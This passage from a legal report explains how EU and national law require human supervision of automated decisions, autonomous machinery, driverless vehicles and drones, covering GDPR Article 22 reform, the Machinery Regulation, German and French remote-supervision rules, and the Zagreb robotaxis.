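This allows the platform to have staff review only the removals that users complain about. If its software removes 100,000 posts in a day and users complain about 2% of them, staff must handle 2,000 complaints. Mistakes in the other 98,000 removals stand unless someone finds them in another way. A user might not complain because the post no longer matters to them, or because they expect the platform to reject the complaint.

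"Supervision" is also less demanding than the Platform Work Directive's requirement that a human make the decision. Software could sort the complaints and propose an answer to each, as long as qualified staff supervise the process and the outcome is not based on automation alone. The Act doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each complaint. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

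Suspending or closing an account can fall under several of these laws. If a video platform automatically closes the account of someone who earns a living from it, the effect may be serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The creator could then argue that the platform needed to meet one of the article's exceptions before closing the account, and that a proper complaints procedure afterwards was not enough.

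### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a different part of the Digital Omnibus package from the one that has since amended the AI Act. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions, which opens Article 22, with a rule that a significant decision may be based solely on automated processing only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards for decisions based on a contract or on consent.

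The more important change is that, under the contract exception, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. The Commission presented this as a matter of legal certainty. Under a very strict reading of "necessary", the exception would almost never apply, because even an online lender that promises an answer within a minute could hire people and answer more slowly.

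European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects to both changes. EDRi (2026) argues that the proposal weakens the article as a structural safeguard by turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also criticises the new necessity test.

The objection to the test seems stronger than the objection to the wording. An organisation would need one of the same three grounds under either wording, although a court might interpret exceptions to a prohibition more narrowly than conditions for a permission. The test, however, could change what companies do. For example, a small lender with 20 applications a day can easily have a person decide them, so under the Working Party's reading it would be hard to justify full automation. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could decide would no longer count against the lender. Applicants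 could still request a review after a refusal, but those who did not know about this right, or who needed the money that day, would lose the benefit of having a person decide first.

The Council's first draft compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed in March. A later draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) of 22 June, amends the article again and seems to restore the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But the draft's preamble keeps the Commission's main point that a human's ability to make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

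Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Rudl attributes Germany's dissatisfaction partly to the lack of an impact assessment. The public dispute was mostly about cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. Negotiations with Parliament can start once it has adopted its own position, expected in February 2027. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a new text.

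## How must robots and autonomous machines be supervised?

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is the main EU law for robots that could injure someone, such as by running them over or crushing a hand. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The regulation adds rules for autonomous machines.

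The duties fall mainly on manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the safety requirements for a machine's design. They cover factory robots, warehouse vehicles and many farm machines. The regulation excludes most household appliances, machines made specially for military or police use, and vehicles that have their own EU approval rules, such as cars and tractors. It can therefore cover a small weeding robot but not a self-driving tractor.

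As under Article 9 of the AI Act, manufacturers must first reduce risks through design, then add protective measures such as guards and sensors, and only then rely on warnings and training. A manufacturer cannot leave a blind spot in a robot's sensors and rely on a person to watch that area.

### What the supervisor can see and do

The regulation defines three terms for machines that move by themselves:

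- **Autonomous mobile machinery** has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, within its area of travel and work, without an operator constantly interacting with it.
- A **supervisor** is the person responsible for supervising such a machine.
- The **supervisory function** is a device for remote surveillance. Through it, the supervisor receives information and alerts and can give the machine a few orders.

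Under the definition, this surveillance is "non permanent", so the supervisor can do other work until an alert arrives. A driver, by contrast, is responsible for the machine's movement, even when steering it remotely. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has neither a driver nor a supervisor in this sense, and the regulation's general rules on guards, sensors and stop controls apply to it.

Section 3.2.4 of the annex requires the supervisory function to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area. The function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention, including ones that are about to happen. A map with a green dot for each robot would probably not be enough, because it would not show that a pallet had slipped on one of them.

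The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. They cannot use the supervisory function to steer a robot around an obstacle, speed it up or switch off its sensors. This is much narrower than Article 14 of the AI Act, under which an overseer should be able to override any output. But a remote supervisor may have less information about the situation than the machine's sensors provide, and a wrong steering command could injure someone. A manufacturer that wants to allow remote steering must meet the rules for remote-controlled machines and their drivers.

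Even these commands may be available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices work. This prevents a supervisor from restarting a robot without knowing who is in front of it. Read literally, the condition also covers the stop command, so a broken camera would disable the remote stop when the supervisor might most want it. A manufacturer could avoid this by making the robot stop automatically whenever the view fails. That would also fit the section's last rule, that the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

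All of this applies only "where relevant", and the regulation does not define when a supervisory function is relevant. Its requirements generally apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so the manufacturer has to decide through a risk assessment. A robot in a fenced storage area that nobody enters might not need a supervisor, while one that crosses a busy loading bay probably would. The ban on operating without an active supervisory function presumably covers only machines that need one. Elsewhere, the regulation provides for machines that run unsupervised, which must give a sound or light warning if a fault could endanger people.

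The section does not require an employer to train the supervisor and sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. The manufacturer's instructions can specify training, and separate EU law on workplace safety requires employers to train people who use work equipment. Member states may add their own rules on use, provided these do not force manufacturers to change the machine.

### The rule against long periods of concentration

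The regulation also limits how much attention a manufacturer can demand from operators. Its ergonomic rules require designs that reduce fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, and one principle is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A machine that is safe only if someone watches eight camera feeds for a whole shift would have trouble meeting this rule. The controls must not overload the operator with information. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour should communicate what it is going to do and why.

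These rules protect "operators", which the regulation defines as people who install, operate, maintain or move machinery, among other tasks. A supervisor who can start a robot and send it to a safe position seems to fit that definition, although the regulation does not state this explicitly. The AI Act has no equivalent rules. Article 14 requires systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it does not discourage designs that need constant attention.

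### Why the machine must be safe by itself

A supervisor who is doing other work will often respond too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and someone steps out 4 metres ahead. If the supervisor needs five seconds to notice the alert, look at the picture and press stop, the robot travels 10 metres before it begins to brake. If the robot itself reacts within 0.2 seconds and slows by 2 metres per second every second, it stops after 1.4 metres.

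The regulation requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's command. For example, if a supervisor presses start while a person is standing in front of the robot, the robot must not drive into them. A steering failure must also not make the machine unsafe.

To protect people, the manufacturer can enclose the machine's working zone with guards or protective devices, or fit the machine with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The manufacturer must do both if the risk assessment requires it. A fence is more predictable than a sensor, but it is of little use for a robot that shares an aisle with warehouse staff.

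### Emergency stops

Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see, identify and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode and stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. A robot arm holding a 40-kilogram casting, for example, must not drop it when someone presses the button. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. When machines work together, the stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor that feeds the robot.

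The regulation calls emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger, can reach the button and presses it in time, and a person trapped by a machine may be unable to do any of this. Hand-held machines do not need an emergency stop, nor do machines on which it would not reduce the risk.

The rules on emergency stops also exclude a mobile machine's travel, which has its own requirements for braking and stopping. A weeding robot, for example, needs an emergency stop for its moving hoes under one set of rules and safe brakes for its wheels under another, though one button could control both.

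### Machines whose behaviour changes

Some machines have what the regulation calls "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of that behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The control system must also meet three conditions:

1. It must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. A weeding robot may learn to recognise new weeds, but it must not learn that the neighbour's field is a convenient place to turn around.
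2. It must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year.
3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The third condition resembles human oversight, but the regulation does not specify who makes the correction or how quickly. A software update from the manufacturer could count, even if it arrived days after the robot began to behave badly. Another rule gives more immediate protection. It forbids the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules, including during the learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The robot may therefore find a shorter route, but it may not reduce its safe distance from people to save time.

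The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot whose image recognition was trained beforehand and no longer changes, which is a common way to use machine learning in products. On a narrow reading, such a robot would not have to meet the three conditions.

The same question affects which machines need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* warns that different interpretations of which products need one can significantly affect how engineers design a machine's safety software. Several industry associations asked the Commission to postpone these assessments for AI until at least 24 months after its official guide settles the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, and the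 Digital Omnibus on AI did not include it.

### A weeding robot loses its connection

Suppose a 600-kilogram robot hoes a vegetable field beside a public footpath at 1 metre per second. According to the risk assessment, the robot needs a supervisory function. A farmer supervises it from her phone.

1. **The obstacle.** A child is kneeling between the rows, partly hidden by leaves. The robot's sensors detect something, and its control system stops the wheels and the hoes. It must do this without waiting for the farmer.
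2. **The alert.** The farmer's phone sounds and shows her the robot's position and a camera picture of the area in front of it.
3. **The decision.** She sees the child and sends a stop command so that the robot will stay where it is. If leaves had covered the camera, the start command would have had to be unavailable, and she would have had to walk to the field.
4. **The lost connection.** The mobile network fails before the child has left. The failure must not make the robot start unexpectedly, change its settings dangerously or disregard the stop command. The supervisory function is now inactive, so the robot must not resume work even if its sensors report that the row is clear.
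5. **The reconnection.** The network returns, which must not cause an unexpected start either. The farmer checks the picture, sees that the child has gone and presses start.

The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard, so a manufacturer might want the robot to resume by itself after a short network failure. That could be reasonable in an isolated field, but the risk assessment should probably rule it out beside a footpath used by children.

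The regulation does not specify how long the connection to a moving robot can fail before the supervisory function counts as inactive. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a specified time, but there is no such rule for autonomous ones. If the manufacturer allows a gap of two seconds, the weeding robot travels 2 metres unsupervised, and if it allows one minute, the robot travels 60 metres. A very short limit would be safer in principle, but in an area with poor reception it could stop the robot dozens of times a day, perhaps in the middle of a farm track where a tractor could hit it.

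### How machinery left the AI Act's main regime

AI that performs a safety function in a machine can also be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a vision system that detects people near a factory robot and slows or stops it. Software that only forecasts the harvest is not a safety component, but software that aims a crop sprayer can be, even if its purpose is to save chemicals, because it could endanger someone standing nearby.

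As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would have applied Article 14, on oversight by design, directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to these systems, mainly the rule that classifies them as high-risk and rules on testing them in real conditions. Article 14 does not apply, nor does Article 26, on the deployer's duties.

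The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

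Article 26 is not among the provisions to reflect, so a warehouse that uses an AI-controlled forklift would have no duty under these rules to choose a supervisor with the necessary competence, training and authority. Workplace safety law covers part of this gap, mainly training, but does not clearly give the supervisor the authority to stop a machine against a manager's wishes.

In August 2026, the Bavarian business association vbw noted that the Commission still had to adopt the delegated acts (*Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December. Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act, but either can block it within two months, or four if they extend the period. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the text by about the start of April 2028.

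Meanwhile, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. This is of limited help for now because most of those standards are unfinished.

### The dispute over separate rules for machines

Industry associations had pressed for the change. In its position paper *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues that the AI Act added a second layer of rules to safety regimes that already worked. Manufacturers did not know how the new AI standards would fit with existing product standards. The bodies that assess machines were not automatically qualified, or willing, to assess AI, which could have created bottlenecks. The association wanted the same change for every product in Annex I.

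The German machine builders' association VDMA argued that existing law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), by the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, presents the aim as a single assessment procedure, not deregulation. It cites Commission estimates that compliance could add up to €319,000 to the cost of one high-risk AI product, or €23,850 to €40,400 if the manufacturer can build on existing procedures. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher.

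The lower range is probably the better guide for established machine builders, who already have to assess risks. Neither figure shows how much the change saves, because the delegated acts must reflect most of the same requirements. The AI Act also already let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Industry's stronger argument is that requirements written for machines can be more precise. An engineer learns more from "stop, start or move to a safe position" than from "intervene in the operation of the system".

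EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, objects that the AI Act was deliberately written to apply across sectors. It argues that machinery law was not designed to address issues such as bias, opacity, worker monitoring or people's ability to contest decisions. A robot that sets the pace of work in a warehouse could affect workers' rights without physically injuring anyone. EDRi also fears that other industries will now ask for the same treatment.

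Annex III of the AI Act addresses part of this concern. Software that evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour is high-risk because of its use in employment, and moving the Machinery Regulation does not change that. The objection is stronger for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. A vision system that recognises people with darker skin less reliably would be a problem of both safety and discrimination, and its treatment will depend on how fully the delegated acts reflect the AI Act's data requirements.

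EDRi also worries about how this combines with the Omnibus's narrower treatment of safety components, because a manufacturer might describe a risky system as a tool for efficiency or quality control. The system would still count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, but someone has to check the manufacturer's claim.

Trade unionists are most concerned about the transition. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written on behalf of the ETUC, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that AI safeguards for machines will now remain unsettled until 2028,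 and that technical standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for all Annex I products to the same date, so the move to Section B does not by itself cause that wait. The move does change what happens if the Commission is late. Under Section A, Article 14 would have applied to machines automatically in August 2028, but now nothing replaces it until a delegated act is in force. Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. That is largely true for data quality and bias, but from January 2027 the Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour partly overlap with the AI Act's, including by requiring records of safety decisions. Those records would not help the forklift driver much, because they exist only to show compliance when a national authority asks for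 them.

### Surgical and care robots

A surgical robot is a medical device, so the main law governing it is the Medical Devices Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of errors in use and take account of the intended users' training and experience. Where machinery law has more specific safety requirements for a hazard, the robot must meet those as well. Whether a surgeon must always make the final decision on carrying out the treatment depends mostly on national medical law and professional standards. The European Parliament wanted a rule requiring this in 2017, but the regulation does not contain one.

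Many surgical robots only translate the surgeon's hand movements into smaller movements of the instruments. If they contain no AI, the AI Act does not apply to them. A robot that uses AI to guide or limit a cut will usually be high-risk, because such devices generally need an outside assessment. The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, so Article 14 will apply to it directly from 2 August 2028. From that date, the surgeon must be able to override the robot and stop it in a safe state. If an instrument is inside the patient, a safe state probably means that the robot holds still and lets the surgeon withdraw the instrument by hand. The hospital, as the deployer, will have the duties in Article 26.

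Two developments could change this. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for Section A products because their own safety laws already offer equal or better protection. It may limit Article 14, among other provisions, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as DIGITALEUROPE notes with approval. If legislators adopt that proposal, hospitals would no longer have duties under Article 26 for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

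The rules for a care robot depend on what its manufacturer intends it to do. An exoskeleton that helps stroke patients relearn walking is a medical device. A robot that carries linen through the same hospital is ordinary machinery, so from January 2027 it will need a supervisory function where relevant. A robot that lifts people out of bed could be either. It is a medical device if its manufacturer gives it a medical purpose, such as compensating for a disability. Even then, although a fault could make it drop a patient, it might fall into the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers usually need no outside assessment. In that case, any AI in it would not be high-risk through the product route, and Article 14 would not apply.

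## How must driverless vehicles and drones be supervised?

When a national authority approves a type of vehicle under the EU's approval rules for cars, the approval is valid in every member state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for vehicles without a driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Member states still decide how companies may operate these vehicles on their roads.

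Cars that keep a driver as a fallback come under a separate UN rule. In Germany, the driver of such a car may turn away from the traffic but must take over immediately when the system requests it. Few people have this option now. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approvals for these systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service.

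### What the vehicle must do by itself

The automated driving system must perform the whole driving task within the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as certain streets, times of day and weather. It must follow the country's traffic rules and respond to roadworks, police officers and emergency vehicles. If a cyclist falls in front of the car, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for a person. The law does not require a human to watch the road, but the vehicle must not create more risk than a manually driven one in a comparable service.

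The system must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" if a fault prevents it from driving or if it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions, for example because heavy snow begins to fall. In this manoeuvre, the vehicle stops in the safest possible place and warns other road users, such as with its hazard lights. The system must aim to do the same after a collision. Passengers must also have a way to request such a stop.

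The braking should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes this hard stops after about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. Harder braking is allowed after a severe failure. The safest possible place may be a parking bay, but a car with broken steering may have to stop in its lane.

The car may leave this state only once an operator or the system's own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. EU law therefore does not guarantee that a person looks at the scene before the car drives on.

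### Does the remote person drive?

The regulation describes an on-board operator, who sits in the vehicle, and a remote intervention operator, who can do the same tasks from elsewhere if it is safe to do so. They may:

- activate, restart or deactivate the driving system;
- request a minimal risk manoeuvre;
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still;
- after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h;
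- change the route or the stops;
- help passengers.

Neither of them may drive, and the system performs the driving task throughout. The remote operator therefore mainly gives authorisation, and can also give a few instructions. A stopped car may need the operator's answer before it can move again, so the role is more than advisory. But an operator who sees the car drifting towards a kerb can only request a stop, not turn the wheel.

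As an exception, someone who is within 10 metres of the vehicle and can see it directly may drive it by remote control at up to 6 km/h, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers decide whether their safety concept needs a remote operator. If it does, the vehicle must have cameras that show the operator its interior and surroundings, a way for passengers to call the operator, and a way for the operator to open any powered doors remotely. The vehicle must also record requests to the operator and the operator's responses. The approval tests must then also consider human failure. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), the French Ministry for Transportation's non-binding guide to remote intervention, notes that the scenarios include the operator's absence and that the assessment covers lost connections and operators' misunderstandings.

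*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly by adding requirements for automated parking. It left the operators' powers unchanged. A self-parking car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Tests must show that someone outside the car can override or deactivate the system, and must also show what happens when a person inside uses the controls. The operating manual must name the people responsible for safe operation.

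The amendment also made it possible to approve self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles remain under a small-series scheme, which allows 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type in the EU per year. In 2022 the Commission planned to have rules for unlimited production by July 2024.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021, before the EU had approval rules for them. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the country's road traffic act, allows them only in operating areas that an authority has approved. It also requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it and authorise manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to operate without this person watching it constantly.

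Suppose a delivery van blocks a driverless taxi's lane, and the only way past it crosses a solid line. The taxi may not break traffic law on its own initiative, so it stops safely and sends the technical supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data about the situation. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. The taxi then drives around the van by itself.

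In other situations that the vehicle cannot handle, such as a confusing building site, the technical supervisor may specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check this instruction and, if it would endanger anyone, must not follow it and must stop safely instead. Article 14 of the AI Act is about a person's power to override a machine, but here the machine can also block a person's instruction. This makes sense when the vehicle's sensors detect a pedestrian whom the supervisor cannot see on the screen. However, a faulty sensor could cause the vehicle to block a safe instruction.

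Most of the technical supervisor's duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function as soon as the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, assess reports about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers immediately after a safe stop. The supervisor and the passengers can also deactivate the driving function at any other time. The act does not list a duty to look for problems that the vehicle fails to report, which makes it more practical for one supervisor to look after several vehicles at once. But a vehicle that fails to detect its own fault may not alert anyone.

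If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop safely by itself. This prevents taxis from driving on when the supervisor can't reach them, but a network failure could stop every driverless taxi in a city at once, leaving some in the way of ambulances.

Germany regulates remote driving separately. A July 2025 regulation lets a person steer a vehicle from a control station, and the law treats that person as the vehicle's driver.

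### How France differs

French law also leaves the driving to the system. An authorised remote operator may activate or deactivate it, instruct it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, and alter the route or stops. The French Ministry for Transportation distinguishes such an instruction from a direct command. For example, if an operator tells a shuttle to pull out from a stop, the system must still carry out the manoeuvre safely and remains responsible for it. French operators seem to have more discretion than German technical supervisors, who may specify a manoeuvre only when the vehicle cannot manage by itself.

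The countries also choose these people differently. A French remote operator needs an authorisation and a driving licence for the category of vehicle. France has a second role for people who check that operators follow the procedures. Some remote tasks fall outside the legal definition of remote intervention but still affect safety. The people who do them do not necessarily need the same authorisation, but the company must authorise them under its own safety management system.

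Germany examines the technical supervisor's background more closely. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which implements the German act, requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, to submit the supervisor's criminal record certificate and information from the registers of driving licences and traffic offences. The keeper must also prove that the vehicle can be deactivated at all times throughout the operating area. As issued in 2022, the regulation also required the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Manufacturers must offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's tasks.

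A German keeper is liable for accidents even without fault, and a technical defect is normally no excuse. The liability limit for personal injury is €10 million, twice the usual amount. German law presumes that a driver is at fault for an accident unless they prove otherwise, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a technical supervisor is liable only under general tort law, if they culpably neglected their duties. The victim has to prove this neglect but loses little, since the keeper's insurer pays anyway. Limiting the supervisor's liability in this way reduces the risk that the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the technology. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer but often struggles to prove a software fault.

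A 1985 French law on traffic accidents similarly lets victims claim from the insurer of a vehicle involved without proving fault. A 2021 ordinance makes the manufacturer criminally liable for unintentional deaths and injuries if it was at fault while the system was driving. A remote operator who carelessly approved a dangerous manoeuvre could presumably still be liable for negligence.

### Driverless taxis in Zagreb

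There has been little to supervise so far. Germany had issued no operating permits for driverless vehicles by 27 April 2026, although companies can run trials under separate test permits. In July, a company in Hamburg began offering autonomous rides to selected passengers (MOIA, *Autonomous Mobility in Hamburg*, 2026).

The Croatian company Verne went further in Zagreb, using cars with driving software from the Chinese company Pony.ai. The service began on 8 April 2026 with about ten vehicles, each with a human operator behind the wheel, according to The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026). In September, Verne removed the operator from rides for invited passengers on a 22-kilometre route to the airport. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a remote team monitors these cars and that the rides take place under Croatian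 rules for testing prototypes. The driverless rides were still running in mid-October, when a reporter tried one for Euronews' *Look, no hands* (2026).

Verne's remote staff appear to authorise manoeuvres, as the EU regulation envisages. EVwire, a news service on electric vehicles, reports that when a car cannot resolve a situation, it calls a remote operator, who selects an answer such as "yes, you can pass". Verne's chief executive told EVwire that the car can drive without an internet connection. That is useful in a tunnel, but German law would require a driverless car to stop once it lost its link to the technical supervisor.

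The fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres autonomously by September, but nearly all with an operator on board, so the figure is of little use for judging remote supervision. Engineers Online's *Robotaxi rijdt zonder bestuurder door Zagreb* (2026) noted in October that independent data on the system's performance were still limited. No European operator seems to have published its number of vehicles per remote employee or its intervention rate.

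An outsider would need to know both how many employees there are per car and how often the cars need help. Suppose two employees supervise ten cars. If each car needs help every 15 minutes and each request takes five minutes, the requests add up to 200 minutes of work per hour, and two people can do only 120. If each car needs help once a day, the same two people will be idle most of the time and may be slow to react when a request comes.

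Records required by German law could eventually provide some of this information. Vehicle keepers must record every intervention by a technical supervisor and the number and times of released manoeuvres. The federal motor transport authority can collect these records and pass the non-personal data to universities for research.

Verne and Pony.ai want to put more than 2,000 driverless taxis on European roads. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, notes that the only EU-wide approval route has an annual cap and that national permissions apply only in the country that grants them. The cap alone would not prevent a fleet of that size, since it applies per vehicle type and year. Differences between national rules may be the greater obstacle, because a company might need different kinds of remote employees in Munich and Lyon.

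### Drones and their remote pilots

The main EU rules for drone flights are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020. Unlike the rules for driverless cars, they are written mainly for flights with a remote pilot. EU aviation law defines a remote pilot as a person who operates the flight controls manually or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time.

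The rules become stricter as the risk increases:

- **Open category.** Drones under 25 kg can fly without prior authorisation, generally no higher than 120 metres. The pilot must keep the drone in sight, with exceptions for drones that follow their pilot and for flights with an observer. They must be able to maintain control unless the link fails, and must end the flight if it endangers people, animals, property or other aircraft.
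- **Specific category.** Riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. For some standard flights a declaration is enough, but the pilot must then be able to maintain control and may fly only one drone at a time.
- **Certified category.** Flights that carry passengers, for example, need safeguards similar to those for crewed aircraft.

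The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene, however sophisticated its software is. A drone that uses AI to choose its own path around a wind turbine is flying automatically if its pilot can take over, while a much simpler drone following a fixed route is autonomous if nobody can interrupt it. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a flight does not become autonomous merely because the link to the pilot fails.

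According to EASA, autonomous operations are allowed in the specific and certified categories but not in the open category. In the specific category, the operator must make sure that a person or a system performs each of the pilot's tasks in every phase of the flight. For example, a company that inspects a pipeline with an autonomous drone must decide before the flight how the drone will avoid a rescue helicopter, because nobody can redirect it in the air.

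A driverless taxi in Zagreb might not count as autonomous under this definition, because remote staff can intervene. A technical supervisor in Germany would not be a remote pilot in the usual sense, because they do not have to monitor the vehicle's course.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA has developed a finer scale for AI in aviation generally. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in the second issue of March 2024, distinguishes six levels by how decisions are shared between people and the system:

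| Level | The system's role | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to collect and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person if necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

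A tool that suggests airports for an emergency landing would be level 1B, since the pilot still chooses. If the tool chose the airport and began the descent while the pilot watched, it would be level 2B. The pilot could still intervene, but would have to notice a bad choice after the aircraft had started to act on it.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal includes specifications on human factors, data and software. It covers levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, where human authority is weakest. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Operators still need any approval the aviation rules require, because the levels do not by themselves permit or prohibit anything.

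### The AI Act's indirect effect

Cars and aircraft, including many drones, fall under Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages write that the Act classifies autonomous driving systems as high-risk and therefore subjects manufacturers to strict documentation and transparency duties. These systems can be high-risk, but that classification does not impose those duties on products under Section B.

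Under the AI Act, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it adopts certain new rules under vehicle and aviation law. It could, for example, add a requirement for remote supervision the next time it amends the approval rules for driverless cars. The March 2026 amendment to those rules came before this obligation applied, and its preamble does not mention the AI Act.

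The Digital Omnibus on AI extended the instruction to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, which concern crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the legislators calling this a "technical correction". The AI Act had already covered the articles on drones and aircraft design, so the Omnibus changes little for drones. Aviation authorities keep their existing procedures for approval and enforcement.

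This obligation is weaker than the one for machinery because it sets no deadline for cars and aircraft, and "taken into account" leaves room to decide that a requirement does not suit the sector. This flexibility is reasonable, since a general power to override any output could be dangerous in a car at 50 km/h. The obligation also covers only the requirements for a system's design, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A taxi company's duty to choose competent remote staff and give them enough authority therefore depends mainly on national law.

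The AI Act can still apply directly to other software on the same vehicle. If the police use a drone to identify people in a crowd by their faces, the face recognition system is high-risk because of how it is used. From December 2027, Article 14 will apply to the matches it produces, while the aviation rules will still determine who must be able to control the drone.

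## Do the rules put the human in the loop or on it?

Asking what happens when the human does nothing makes it easier to compare the rules for credit scores, couriers, robots and taxis. The human is in the loop if nothing takes effect, and on the loop if the system carries on. A delivery platform may not suspend a courier until an employee decides to, so that employee is in the loop. A warehouse robot keeps driving while its supervisor does other work, so the supervisor is on the loop.

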